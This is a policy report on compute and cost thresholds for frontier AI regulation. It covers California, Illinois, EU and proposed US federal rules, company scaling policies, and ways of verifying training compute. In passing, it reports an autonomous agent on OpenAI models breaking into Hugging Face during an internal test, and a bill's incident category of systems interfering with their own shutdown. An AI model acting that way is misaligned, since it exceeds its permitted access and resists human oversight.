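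McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the American figure to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies to tell the Commerce Department about their plans to train models above 10^26 FLOP, who held the finished models' parameters, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the limit was only 10^23. These limits applied until the department set its own, which it was supposed to keep up to date. In September 2024 it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. SB 53 kept the order's 10^26 limit but does not require companies to give notice of a planned training run.

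### What the reports leave out

In California, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model; passing 10^26 FLOP does not in itself require a report. The report gives the release date, the languages and output types the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

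None of these documents has to state how much compute a model's training used, and a growth trigger would need that figure for at least two models. Someone who collected every report a company had filed in California still could not tell whether its latest model used 1.2 or 12 times the compute of the one before. The EU's AI Act requires developers to record training compute in technical documents that the Commission's AI Office can request, but no EU rule requires anyone to compare a developer's latest figure with its previous one.

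The American limit also misses some important models. GPT-4 would be over the European limit but well under the American one. If Sam McCandlish's account is right, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are presumably not "frontier models" under SB 53, although a single larger model would make Anthropic a frontier developer.

The revenue test can lag behind a company's rapid growth. A company with revenue of $450 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028, because the state laws use only revenue from the previous calendar year.

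Illinois has a rule that is triggered partly by change. From January 2027, the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer must renew the statement every year, and sooner if the model changes ownership or there is a "material change" to the information in the last statement. The statement must include the company's names and addresses and, if it is privately held, anyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. The state's emergency management agency can ask for more information.

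If the agency asked for training compute, a large increase would probably count as a material change, so Illinois would in effect have a growth trigger even though it hasn't passed one. The trigger would be weak because the law gives no percentage and the comparison would always be with the latest statement, so every renewal would reset the baseline.

### The federal bills of 2026

Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would create federal limits. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, starts from the same 10^26 FLOP and adds two tiers based on money. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out the cumulative duties.

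| Tier (all above 10^26 FLOP) | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | no minimum | no minimum | public report at each release; incident reports |
| Large | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion | safety framework; yearly audit; registration |
| Very large | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion | continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

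The 36-month period rolls forward, with a new calculation on the first day of each month. This avoids the delay in the state laws, but the bill still has no growth trigger, because it counts total spending in the period regardless of whether it rose. Suppose one developer spends $334 million a year for three years. Another spends $60 million, then $209 million, then $731 million, growing 3.5-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's cost trend. Both have now spent $1 billion, and if their revenue is high enough, both are in the large tier. They have the same duties this year, even though next year the first will spend another $334 million and the second about $2.6 billion.

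The tiers have one tenfold step in spending, from $1 billion to $10 billion, and no further steps above that. A developer that stayed on the 3.5-fold annual trend would go from $1 billion to $10 billion in about 22 months.

The other bill is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from U.S. House members Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and to report incidents, such as a system interfering with its own shutdown, to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of them. The bill covers a system only if its computing would cost more than $100 million at prevailing U.S. cloud computing prices, and if its operator offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

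A fixed dollar limit allows more compute as computing gets cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, $100 million buys about 1.4×10^26 FLOP. If the compute a dollar rents in the cloud grew by 49 per cent a year, as chip performance per dollar has since 2023, the same money would buy about 3.2×10^26 FLOP two years later. A developer could therefore more than double its compute in that time and stay under the limit.

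The bill also does not make clear whether the prevailing price is the price when the company trained the system or the price today. If it is today's price, the law could stop covering a system that has not changed, because computing that cost $120 million would cost only about $81 million a year later.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also raises doubt about whether the bill would cover an incident that OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced it. An autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. The incident began in an internal test with a model that OpenAI had not released, and the bill doesn't cover structured tests or systems that a company keeps to itself.

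Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed that bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and Trahan has been rewriting it since. She may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). Her new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors with little human involvement. She published an outline on 19 November but had not released the bill text a week later.

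Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu has said his bill could pass before then. In October he was sceptical about a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

The rewrite also matters for the state limits. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the act targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. Her outline would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

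### Europe's one-third guideline

The EU does have one numerical test that compares a model with an earlier one. Companies often train another developer's finished model further, and the AI Act doesn't specify when this makes them responsible for the result. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission offered an indicative threshold, under which a company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

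If the original model took 3×10^25 FLOP to train, for example, another company could use up to 10^25 FLOP on further training and legally remain only a user of the model. Above that, it would have a provider's duties. For an ordinary model, these cover only the modification, so the company would document its own changes and training data. If the original model poses a systemic risk, the company would also have to notify the Commission and test for and reduce risk. The Commission acknowledged in the guidelines that few modifications at the time were large enough to meet the threshold.

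A third is close to the 30 per cent that counts as a significant breach of the original baseline under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, but the guideline has a different purpose. It is meant to determine who is responsible for a model. It does not apply when a developer continues training its own model, because the Commission treats that work as part of the same model's life. The one-third test also does not involve comparing a new model with the previous one, so it would not apply if OpenAI trained a model with a hundred times the compute of its predecessor.

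The modifier cannot raise the baseline in this test, because the baseline is another company's completed training run. But the test applies to each company's work separately. If one company adds 30 per cent to the original compute and a second adds another 30 per cent to the result, the model has had at least 60 per cent more training compute than the original, and neither company counts as its provider.

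A company that modifies someone else's model often does not know the baseline, which is the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot reasonably estimate it either, the Commission's guideline instead uses a third of a legal limit. That limit is 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses a systemic risk, and otherwise 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose.

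The relative test then becomes a fixed one, which is sometimes much stricter. For an original model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP, a third is about 6.7×10^25 FLOP, while the substitute limit is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, one-twentieth as much. A company therefore has good reason to ask the original developer how much compute was used to train the model.

### Substantial changes without a number

SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. This test compares the new version with the old one, but the law doesn't specify how much change is substantial. Each large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides this, so it chooses the quantity to measure, the baseline and the size of change that matters. A developer that compared each version only with the one before would never have to report growth that happened in small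 steps.

The FRONTIER Act would take this decision away from developers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications. But the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature, that requires a new risk assessment. Extra training would probably qualify only if it led to such a change.

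The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, also published in July 2025, comes somewhat closer to a growth trigger. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to run lighter tests at certain points during a model's development. They choose these trigger points themselves and can define them by training compute, among other measures.

### What the companies promised

Three leading developers once set themselves numerical growth triggers based on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new model is trained with twice as many operations as an old one, and better algorithms make each operation twice as effective, effective compute has risen fourfold.

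The last two columns of the table show how often each trigger would apply if effective compute grew fivefold a year, as raw compute does, or fifteenfold a year, with better algorithms contributing a further factor of three. That factor of three is only an illustration.

| Company and document | Trigger for new tests | Months at 5× a year | Months at 15× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | more than 2× effective compute | 5 | 3 |
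| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | 4× effective compute, or three months | 10 | 6 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 | 6× effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | 13 | 8 |

All three companies used multiples to set when they planned to run tests. Running tests is more useful than just filing a number. Google DeepMind described its testing intervals as an aim. OpenAI also promised to test as often as needed to catch any significant change in ability, including after a major algorithmic breakthrough.

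OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not specify the baseline. Anthropic did in the October 2024 version of its policy, using the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment. A newer model needed a new assessment if it had at least four times that model's effective compute, or if six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had built up.

This baseline was well designed because, unlike a weapons programme's baseline before 2006, it could move only when Anthropic did a full assessment, which was what the trigger was meant to bring about. Suppose Anthropic had fully assessed one model and then trained three more, each with 1.8 times the effective compute of the last. None of the three would have reached the fourfold trigger if compared with its immediate predecessor, but the third would have had 5.8 times the effective compute of the assessed model and so would have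 needed a full assessment.

None of the companies kept an original baseline in compute, so their triggers did not limit total growth over several assessments. The companies did test models for a fixed set of dangerous abilities. Anthropic, for instance, tested whether a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and it promised stronger safeguards if so. The companies used growth in compute to decide when to test, then chose what to do based on the results. This applied even to a model only slightly larger than its predecessor, provided that someone tested it.

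These rules were weak because each company could rewrite its own. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at least every three months, and the 2024 version extended the interval to six. Google DeepMind's revision of February 2025 and OpenAI's of April 2025 no longer gave a multiple of compute. OpenAI instead listed the kinds of release that need testing, including updates with an unexpectedly large gain in ability. In February 2026, Anthropic reorganised its policy around risk reports due every three to six months, which puts more weight on the calendar than on growth. The companies may have had good technical reasons for these changes, because effective compute is hard to measure when much of a model's improvement comes after its main training run, but outsiders who had relied on the old multiples could not hold the companies to them.

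California's SB 53 now requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty if it does not. If a developer promised in its framework to run new tests after fourfold growth, skipping them would presumably break the law. The developer could still remove the promise, but it would have to publish the amended framework and a justification within 30 days. Illinois will have similar rules from 2028. So although no legislature has written a growth trigger, a company's own trigger can have legal force for as long as the company keeps it.

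### How the legal limits change

A fixed limit also needs occasional revision, and the laws and bills differ on who may revise it and whether they may raise it, lower it, or both.

| Rule | Who can change the limit | Direction | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | the Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | up or down | when necessary |
| California SB 53 | the Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | up or down | advice due by 1 January 2027, then yearly |
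| Illinois SB 315 | the General Assembly, advised by the emergency management agency | up or down | report due by 1 January 2029, then yearly |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | up only | review at least every two years |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | the Secretary of Homeland Security | up or down | within 90 days of enactment, then yearly |

California's yearly review produces only recommendations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *California SB 53* (2025), requires the Department of Technology to advise on whether the definitions still fit, but the 10^26 limit stays until the Legislature passes a new law. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, lists which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make in carrying out the law.

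The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition will cover them, whether the definition is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can check who is covered. A fixed limit on compute does fairly well on the first two. A growth trigger would give developers about as much advance notice, since a developer knows the size of its last model when it plans the next. It would be harder for outsiders to check, because they would have to verify two secret numbers instead of one.

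SB 53 also requires the department to recommend definitions that apply to models "at the frontier" of AI development. Taken literally, this would make the limit rise as frontier models grow. If the department raised the 10^26 FLOP limit to match fivefold annual growth, it would reach about 1.25×10^28 FLOP after three years, and a developer whose models had stayed at 10^27 FLOP would no longer be covered, even though those models would be no safer than before. The Legislature seems to have recognized this problem, since it found in the same law that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

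The FRONTIER Act has the firmer aim of covering only the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary would have to take better algorithms into account, but these usually call for a lower limit, and the bill lets the Under Secretary only raise it. If developers could build an equally dangerous model with a third of the compute after a year, a limit aimed at that danger would have to fall from 10^26 to about 3.3×10^25 FLOP. Only Congress could make that change. Allowing only increases protects smaller companies from an official who suddenly widens the law, and it leaves Congress to decide who should have new duties. However, it also means the Under Secretary could quickly raise the limit as computing gets cheaper but couldn't lower it as algorithms improve.

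Unlike a developer resetting its own baseline, a public body that raises a legal limit makes a decision that applies to every developer at once. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to publish the reasons, wait at least 180 days before the new limit took effect, and leave existing obligations unchanged. Programme managers who got new baselines approved before 2006 did none of these things.

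Raising a fixed limit may still hide growth from officials much as resetting a baseline does. If the limit rose from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, a developer at 2×10^26 could grow fivefold before it had to report again. Regular increases would give the whole industry a moving baseline, and a regulator that looked only at the current limit would lose track of how much developers' training compute had grown. The 2006 transition clause kept the first baselines of weapons programmes in their later reports. A law that raises its compute limit could likewise require developers already covered to keep reporting their training compute, even if it dropped their other duties.

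## How are training compute and cost counted, and who can check them?

Developers can estimate a training run's compute from the size of the model and its data, or from the chips they used and how long they ran them. The two estimates should roughly agree. Estimates differ much more depending on which work developers decide to count. Outsiders have few ways to check the figures.

### Two ways to estimate compute

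The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines for AI developers. For a large language model of the usual design, the first is

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *C* is training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model processes. The model performs about two operations per parameter when it reads a token, and about four more when it works out how to adjust the parameter. Repeated data counts each time. One of the Commission's examples is a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so *D* is about 10 trillion.

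The formula is for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 300 billion parameters but uses 30 billion for each token, putting the full 300 billion into the formula gives an answer ten times too high.

The second method uses the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the length of the run in seconds, *H* is each chip's top speed and *U* is utilisation, the share of that speed the chips reach.

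Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 300 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The training run takes 70 days on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at 40 per cent of its top speed of 989 trillion operations a second.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data | 6 × (3×10^11) × (2×10^13) | 3.6×10^25 FLOP |
| Chips and time | 16,000 × 6,048,000 × (9.89×10^14) × 0.40 | 3.8×10^25 FLOP |

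The results differ by 6 per cent, which could easily come from work the chips had to repeat after a fault. Utilisation is usually the least certain of these numbers. The Commission assumes 50 per cent in its examples, and the same assumption here would give 4.8×10^25 FLOP, a third more than the first method gives.

A chip's top speed also depends on numerical precision. Chips can typically perform about twice as many operations a second if each number uses half as many bits. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that switches to lower precision could double its counted compute without using more chips or time.

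The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. That margin is reasonable for a fixed limit but loose for a growth trigger. A developer could report a run at anywhere from 77 to 143 per cent of its true size, so two identical runs could appear to differ by 86 per cent, which is more than any of the cost-growth thresholds in the Nunn-McCurdy Act.

### Which work counts

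Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from a very large body of data. They gave three reasons. First, scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, so there was no comparable evidence for a broader total. Second, fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of examples, usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Third, many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so continual measurement is impractical.

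They accepted that work after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Their second reason has since weakened. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, report that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on later training. Their study, which Heim also co-wrote, recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to updating a model's parameters.

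A growth trigger that ignored training after the main run could miss a large increase in compute. If a developer kept its main run at 3.6×10^25 FLOP but raised later training from 1 per cent of that amount to 100 per cent, total compute would rise by 98 per cent with no change in the main-run figure.

The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act count the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant modification by the developer. This partly answers Heim and Koessler's practical objection, because a developer does not have to track what its customers do with the model. The Commission's guidelines also count the computation used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model), unless the data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100.

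In that example, the discarded samples account for most of the compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the same model does both and the samples are equally long, generation takes 200 units of work and training takes 60. Applying the usual formula to only the 10 chosen samples would count less than a quarter of the total. Reinforcement learning can be undercounted in a similar way, since the model may generate many attempts for each one it learns from.

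*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes the widest count, which covers all the technical work a developer does to produce a model, including abandoned versions and any "teacher" model whose outputs help train the final one. The table applies each approach to a hypothetical project built around the run in the earlier example.

| Work | Compute (10^25 FLOP) | Heim and Koessler | Illinois law and FRONTIER Act | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
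|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 3.6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.9 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Private synthetic data | 0.5 | no | not named | yes | yes |
| Training a teacher model | 3.0 | no | not named | no | yes |
| Training reward models, which score the main model's answers | 0.2 | no | not named | no | yes |
| Failed runs and experiments | 1.8 | no | not named | no | yes |
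| Tests for dangerous abilities | 0.2 | no | not named | no | no |
| **Total** | 10.2 | **3.6** | **at least 4.5** | **5.0** | **10.0** |

The widest count is almost three times the narrowest, a far larger gap than that between the two estimation methods. The Commission leaves out failed experiments because they improve a model only through what people learn from them. That makes some sense for judging a single model, but the official total can then stay flat while a company's research grows quickly.

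None of these counts includes the compute a model uses to answer users after release. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime relies on training compute and that none attaches a duty to this later use.

A single figure also cannot show whether pre-training or later training has grown. A few proposals for international agreements treat the two separately. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals and lists one that would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP in total or 10^23 FLOP after pre-training. A reporting rule could similarly require two figures.

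Adding up totals that include earlier training can also count the same compute more than once. If a developer trains a base model with 3.6×10^25 FLOP and releases three successive versions, each adding 0.9×10^25 FLOP to the last, their cumulative compute is 4.5, 5.4 and 6.3×10^25 FLOP. Each total is correct for its version, but their sum counts the main run three times.

### What a training run costs

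The price of the same 70-day run depends on how the developer pays for its chips. The run takes about 27 million chip-hours. The table uses Heim and Koessler's rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour and an assumed purchase price of $40,000 per chip, including its share of the servers and cabling. It leaves out electricity and buildings for the purchased chips.

| Way of counting | Cost of the run |
|---|---|
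| Rented chips | $48 million |
| Owned chips, cost spread over four years | $31 million |
| Owned chips, cost spread over six years | $20 million |
| Owned chips, whole price counted at purchase | $640 million |

Depreciation spreads the price of equipment over its working life. If a company decides its chips will last six years instead of four, the chip cost it records for the same training run falls by a third. If it made that change between two models, a real 50 per cent increase in chip cost would not appear in its records.

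The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would avoid this problem by counting amounts when a developer pays or incurs them, regardless of how it accounts for them. But if buying chips counts as development spending, the whole $640 million would enter the bill's 36-month total at once and drop out three years later, even if the chips were still training models.

Large developers get computing through several arrangements at once. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, Anthropic gets computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, uses Nvidia chips owned by SpaceX, and has begun to sign its own leases. A rule would need one counting method that covers all of these, or a change of supplier could look like a change in training cost.

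Counting training compute and cost also requires separating training from other uses of computing. Anthropic told investors that all its work shares a single pool of computing, but did not explain how it divides that pool. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that of the $8.95 billion spent on computing in the first half of 2026, $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of that $5.93 billion was spent on a particular model.

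The final training run may be only a small part of the total cost. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. DeepSeek reported less than $6 million for its V3 model, but Casper and colleagues note that this excludes the teacher model. The Decoder puts the value of DeepSeek's chips at about $1 billion. These figures can all be accurate because they measure different things.

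Definitions of cost also differ on whether to count salaries. Casper and colleagues leave out human labour, while the FRONTIER Act's definition covers any amount attributable to AI development, which presumably includes researchers' pay. That pay is becoming a less useful measure of effort. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that each month since April 2026, the value of Anthropic staff's Claude usage at customer prices has exceeded the company's spending on personnel, excluding shares. If a rule counted wages but ignored computing for internal use, a company that replaced engineers' work with Claude's would seem to be spending less on development. Valuing that computing at customer prices would be a poor solution, because the company sets the prices and a price cut would look like a fall in activity.

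### Why a rule may need both measures

Compute can double while cost stays flat. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year, and at that rate doubling takes about 21 months. If the developer in the example also raised utilisation from 40 to 54 per cent, the doubling could take one year, because 1.49 × 1.35 is about 2. The developer's next run would then use about 7.7×10^25 FLOP and still cost $48 million, so a trigger based on cost would not go off.

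Cost can also rise without a rise in compute. If the developer paid specialists $50 million to write training examples, the cost of the project would roughly double and its FLOP total would hardly change. Casper and colleagues similarly contrast human-written data, which is expensive but takes no computation, with machine-generated data, which is cheap but takes a lot of computation. They recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which can trigger a duty.

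The Nunn-McCurdy Act adjusts for general inflation, while the FRONTIER Act only lists inflation among the things an official must consider when deciding whether to raise a threshold. Even with an inflation adjustment, a rule would still need to count both compute and cost. If general prices and the developer's bill both rise by 3 per cent, its real cost is unchanged, but it may be getting 50 per cent more compute. A rule could instead adjust costs for the falling price of computing, but the result would be little more than a rough estimate of compute, which the developer can measure directly.

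### The seven principles and a change of method

Casper and colleagues designed their principles for fixed limits. A growth trigger compares figures from different years, which makes some of the principles more useful and others harder to apply.

| Principle | Effect on a growth trigger |
|---|---|
| Count all the project's technical costs and compute | captures growth outside the main run, but the developer must divide shared research between models |
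| Leave out free, open resources made by others | a switch to or from an open model can look like a large change |
| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | small effect if the trigger is a multiple |
| Allow reasonable estimates | safe only if the assumptions stay the same |
| Require itemised reports | allows officials to recalculate an old baseline |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | catches growth in either one |
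| Update thresholds and standards regularly | each update can act as a reset |

The exemption for open resources has the largest effect on a single run. If a developer downloads an open model that took 3.6×10^25 FLOP to train and adds 0.9×10^25 of its own, Casper and colleagues would count only the 0.9×10^25. The European Commission would count the full 4.5×10^25, because it includes the training behind any existing model that a developer builds into a new one. If the developer then trained a 4.5×10^25 FLOP model from scratch, its compute would have grown fivefold by Casper and colleagues' method but not at all by the Commission's. Casper and colleagues have a good practical reason for the exemption, because a developer often cannot find out how much compute an open model took. They would still let regulators count a model that the same developer had released recently, for example within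 the previous six months.

The safety exemption looks less troublesome. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic said that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research computing in a sample week in July 2026, and 12 per cent of the computing for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic classed work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally, which is close to the test Casper and colleagues propose. Leaving out 6 or even 12 per cent would barely affect a threefold trigger. The FRONTIER Act instead counts spending on security and evaluation, so a developer that tested its models more thoroughly would move closer to the bill's heavier duties.

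Regular updates to counting standards cause the most difficulty. Casper and colleagues suggest revising the standards every three or six months because training methods change so quickly. But suppose the developer in the earlier table doubles every kind of work for its second model, while the regulator switches from counting the whole project to counting only the main run. The recorded figure falls 28 per cent, from 10.0 to 7.2. If the regulator had made the opposite change and the developer had not grown, the figure would have risen from 3.6 to 10.0 and set off a false alarm. A change of method therefore has the same effect as re-baselining, even if everyone acts honestly.

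When the counting method changes, officials should recalculate the old baseline with the new method before measuring growth. Itemised reports make this possible because officials can add up the same categories for each model.

| Event | Whole project (10^25 FLOP) | Main run (10^25 FLOP) | Growth over first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model finished | 10.0 | 3.6 | none |
| Second model finished | 20.0 | 7.2 | twofold |
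| Regulator switches to main run only | no new model | no new model | still twofold |
| Third model finished | not required | 14.4 | fourfold |

If the developer had filed only the 10.0 for its first model, officials would have nothing to compare with the 14.4. They could ask for the second model's figures under both methods and multiply the two growth rates. This also gives fourfold growth here, but it is less reliable if some kinds of work are growing faster than others.

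Itemised baselines have helped in defence procurement. In the dispute over the Global Hawk drone, GAO could point out that the 2002 baseline had included sensors the Air Force later left out.

### Checking the figures

Governments mostly have to rely on developers' own reports of how much compute they used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of the EU, the US or the UK has set up an independent technical way to check reported compute or find undisclosed training runs.

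The EU has gone furthest in requiring developers to show how they calculated their compute. A developer that notifies the Commission of a model above its limit must give the estimated compute and explain how it was estimated, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information, carry out its own evaluations and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

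Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both standard estimates, so that officials can check whether they agree. To halve the compute figure for the run in the earlier example, a developer would have to falsify the number of parameters or tokens as well as the chips, days or utilisation, which makes it harder to lie consistently. Reporting both estimates does not reveal a run that the developer leaves out, however, and all the numbers still come from the same company.

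They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. An honest developer's models could look suspicious under that test if it trains more efficiently than its competitors, as Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the company believes it does, according to ITHome. Their proposed protected channels for whistleblowers would help with undisclosed runs, because large runs involve many employees.

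Erben and colleagues propose that developers file a first notice three or four weeks before training, a fuller one when training ends, and another when the model is final. For a growth trigger, the first notice would give early warning, and the last would supply the figure to record as the next baseline.

Cloud companies could provide the most practical outside check. They already record which chips each customer uses and for how many hours, for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now. But each provider's records cover only the computing it supplies. A developer with Anthropic's range of suppliers would appear in several sets of records, and any chips it owned would appear in none. Erben and colleagues add that the EU's power to demand such data is unclear, and that providers may resist to protect customer confidentiality.

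Billing records also do not show what the chips were doing. Researchers have built software that identifies AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. But if only 2 in every 100 jobs were training and the software was equally accurate on both kinds of job, about 7 in 10 of the jobs it flagged would not be training. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who try to disguise their work.

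Ansari reviews 20 hardware-based mechanisms in all. The table shows those that bear most directly on a compute figure.

| Mechanism | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | chip-hours for each customer | usable now | no view of other providers or owned chips |
| Power monitoring | rough level of activity at a site | usable now for rough checks | other heavy computing looks similar |
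| Site inspection | the chips and records at a data centre | usable now | takes many people and is not continuous |
| Secure areas on chips | signed evidence of what a chip ran | needs research | current versions do not cover many chips working together |
| Training transcripts | saved stages of a model that an inspector can partly rerun | needs research | no proven, efficient method yet |
| Meters on chips | number of operations performed | needs research | years from wide use |

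Meters on chips would come closest to measuring FLOP directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and a determined owner could probably alter the readings. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. If work began now, they would be widespread enough between about 2032 and the end of 2034. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would increase several thousandfold by the earlier date.

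A regulator that wanted to start sooner would have to combine the developer's itemised report with billing records and occasional inspections. These would probably reveal a missing training run or a threefold error, but they could not reliably confirm growth of 15 per cent.

### Independent auditors

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The National Law Review reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing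 to obtain an audit, and up to $3 million for later ones.

These auditors could check compute figures, but the law does not require them to. They examine whether the developer has followed its rules on safety frameworks and public reports. An auditor might need a FLOP total to decide whether a model is above 10^26 FLOP, but would have no reason to compare that total with the previous model's. Illinois could close this gap with a one-sentence amendment adding an itemised compute statement to the audit.

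The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit for large developers would be similar. Licensed organisations would assess very large developers and report at least every six months. They would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a significant change in risk. A large jump in compute might count as such a change, but officials could respond to it only if they already knew about it.

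There may not be many qualified firms. The bill would require GAO to report every year on how many organisations are licensed, how independent they are and whether they have enough capacity. But checking a compute total is a narrower task than judging whether a model is safe, and an accountant working with a computer engineer could do much of it.

### Who could approve and keep the baseline

No AI law assigns anyone to approve a compute baseline. In defence, officials of the department that wants a weapon approve its baseline, an arrangement that allowed frequent resets before 2006. The AI equivalent would be letting developers approve their own baselines.

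It would be safer for the developer to calculate the compute and cost of each completed run, an independent auditor to check them, and a public agency to accept the figures and keep the record. Only the agency should be able to change the record, and it should add corrections as new entries without deleting the old ones. Each entry would need the itemised figures, the method, the auditor's name and the reason for any change. The European Commission's AI Office could be that agency in the EU, since it can already request the documents. In the US, the obvious candidate is the Under Secretary that the FRONTIER Act would create. Illinois's emergency management agency could hold the figures for its own state, but separate state records might have different baselines for the same developer.

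Leaving the record with developers and auditors would be risky. Illinois lets a developer forbid its auditor to copy, keep or remove material, so a new auditor might have only the developer's own copy of an earlier figure. The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers and their licensed assessors to keep assessment reports and supporting material for at least five years, but a fixed baseline needs its records for as long as it is in use. Under that five-year minimum, the evidence for a 2027 baseline could be gone by 2033.

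Developers have a legitimate interest in secrecy, because a compute total can help competitors work out how efficiently a company trains its models. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing Anthropic's figures hurt the company competitively, but thought the public interest now outweighed that harm. EU law requires the Commission to keep trade secrets confidential. Illinois lets developers remove trade secrets from published audit reports and exempts the unredacted versions from public-records requests. But Illinois entitles its state agency only to a redacted copy, so an official who needed the compute figure might not see it. The FRONTIER Act handles this better, because officials could see the full assessment on request while the public got a redacted version.

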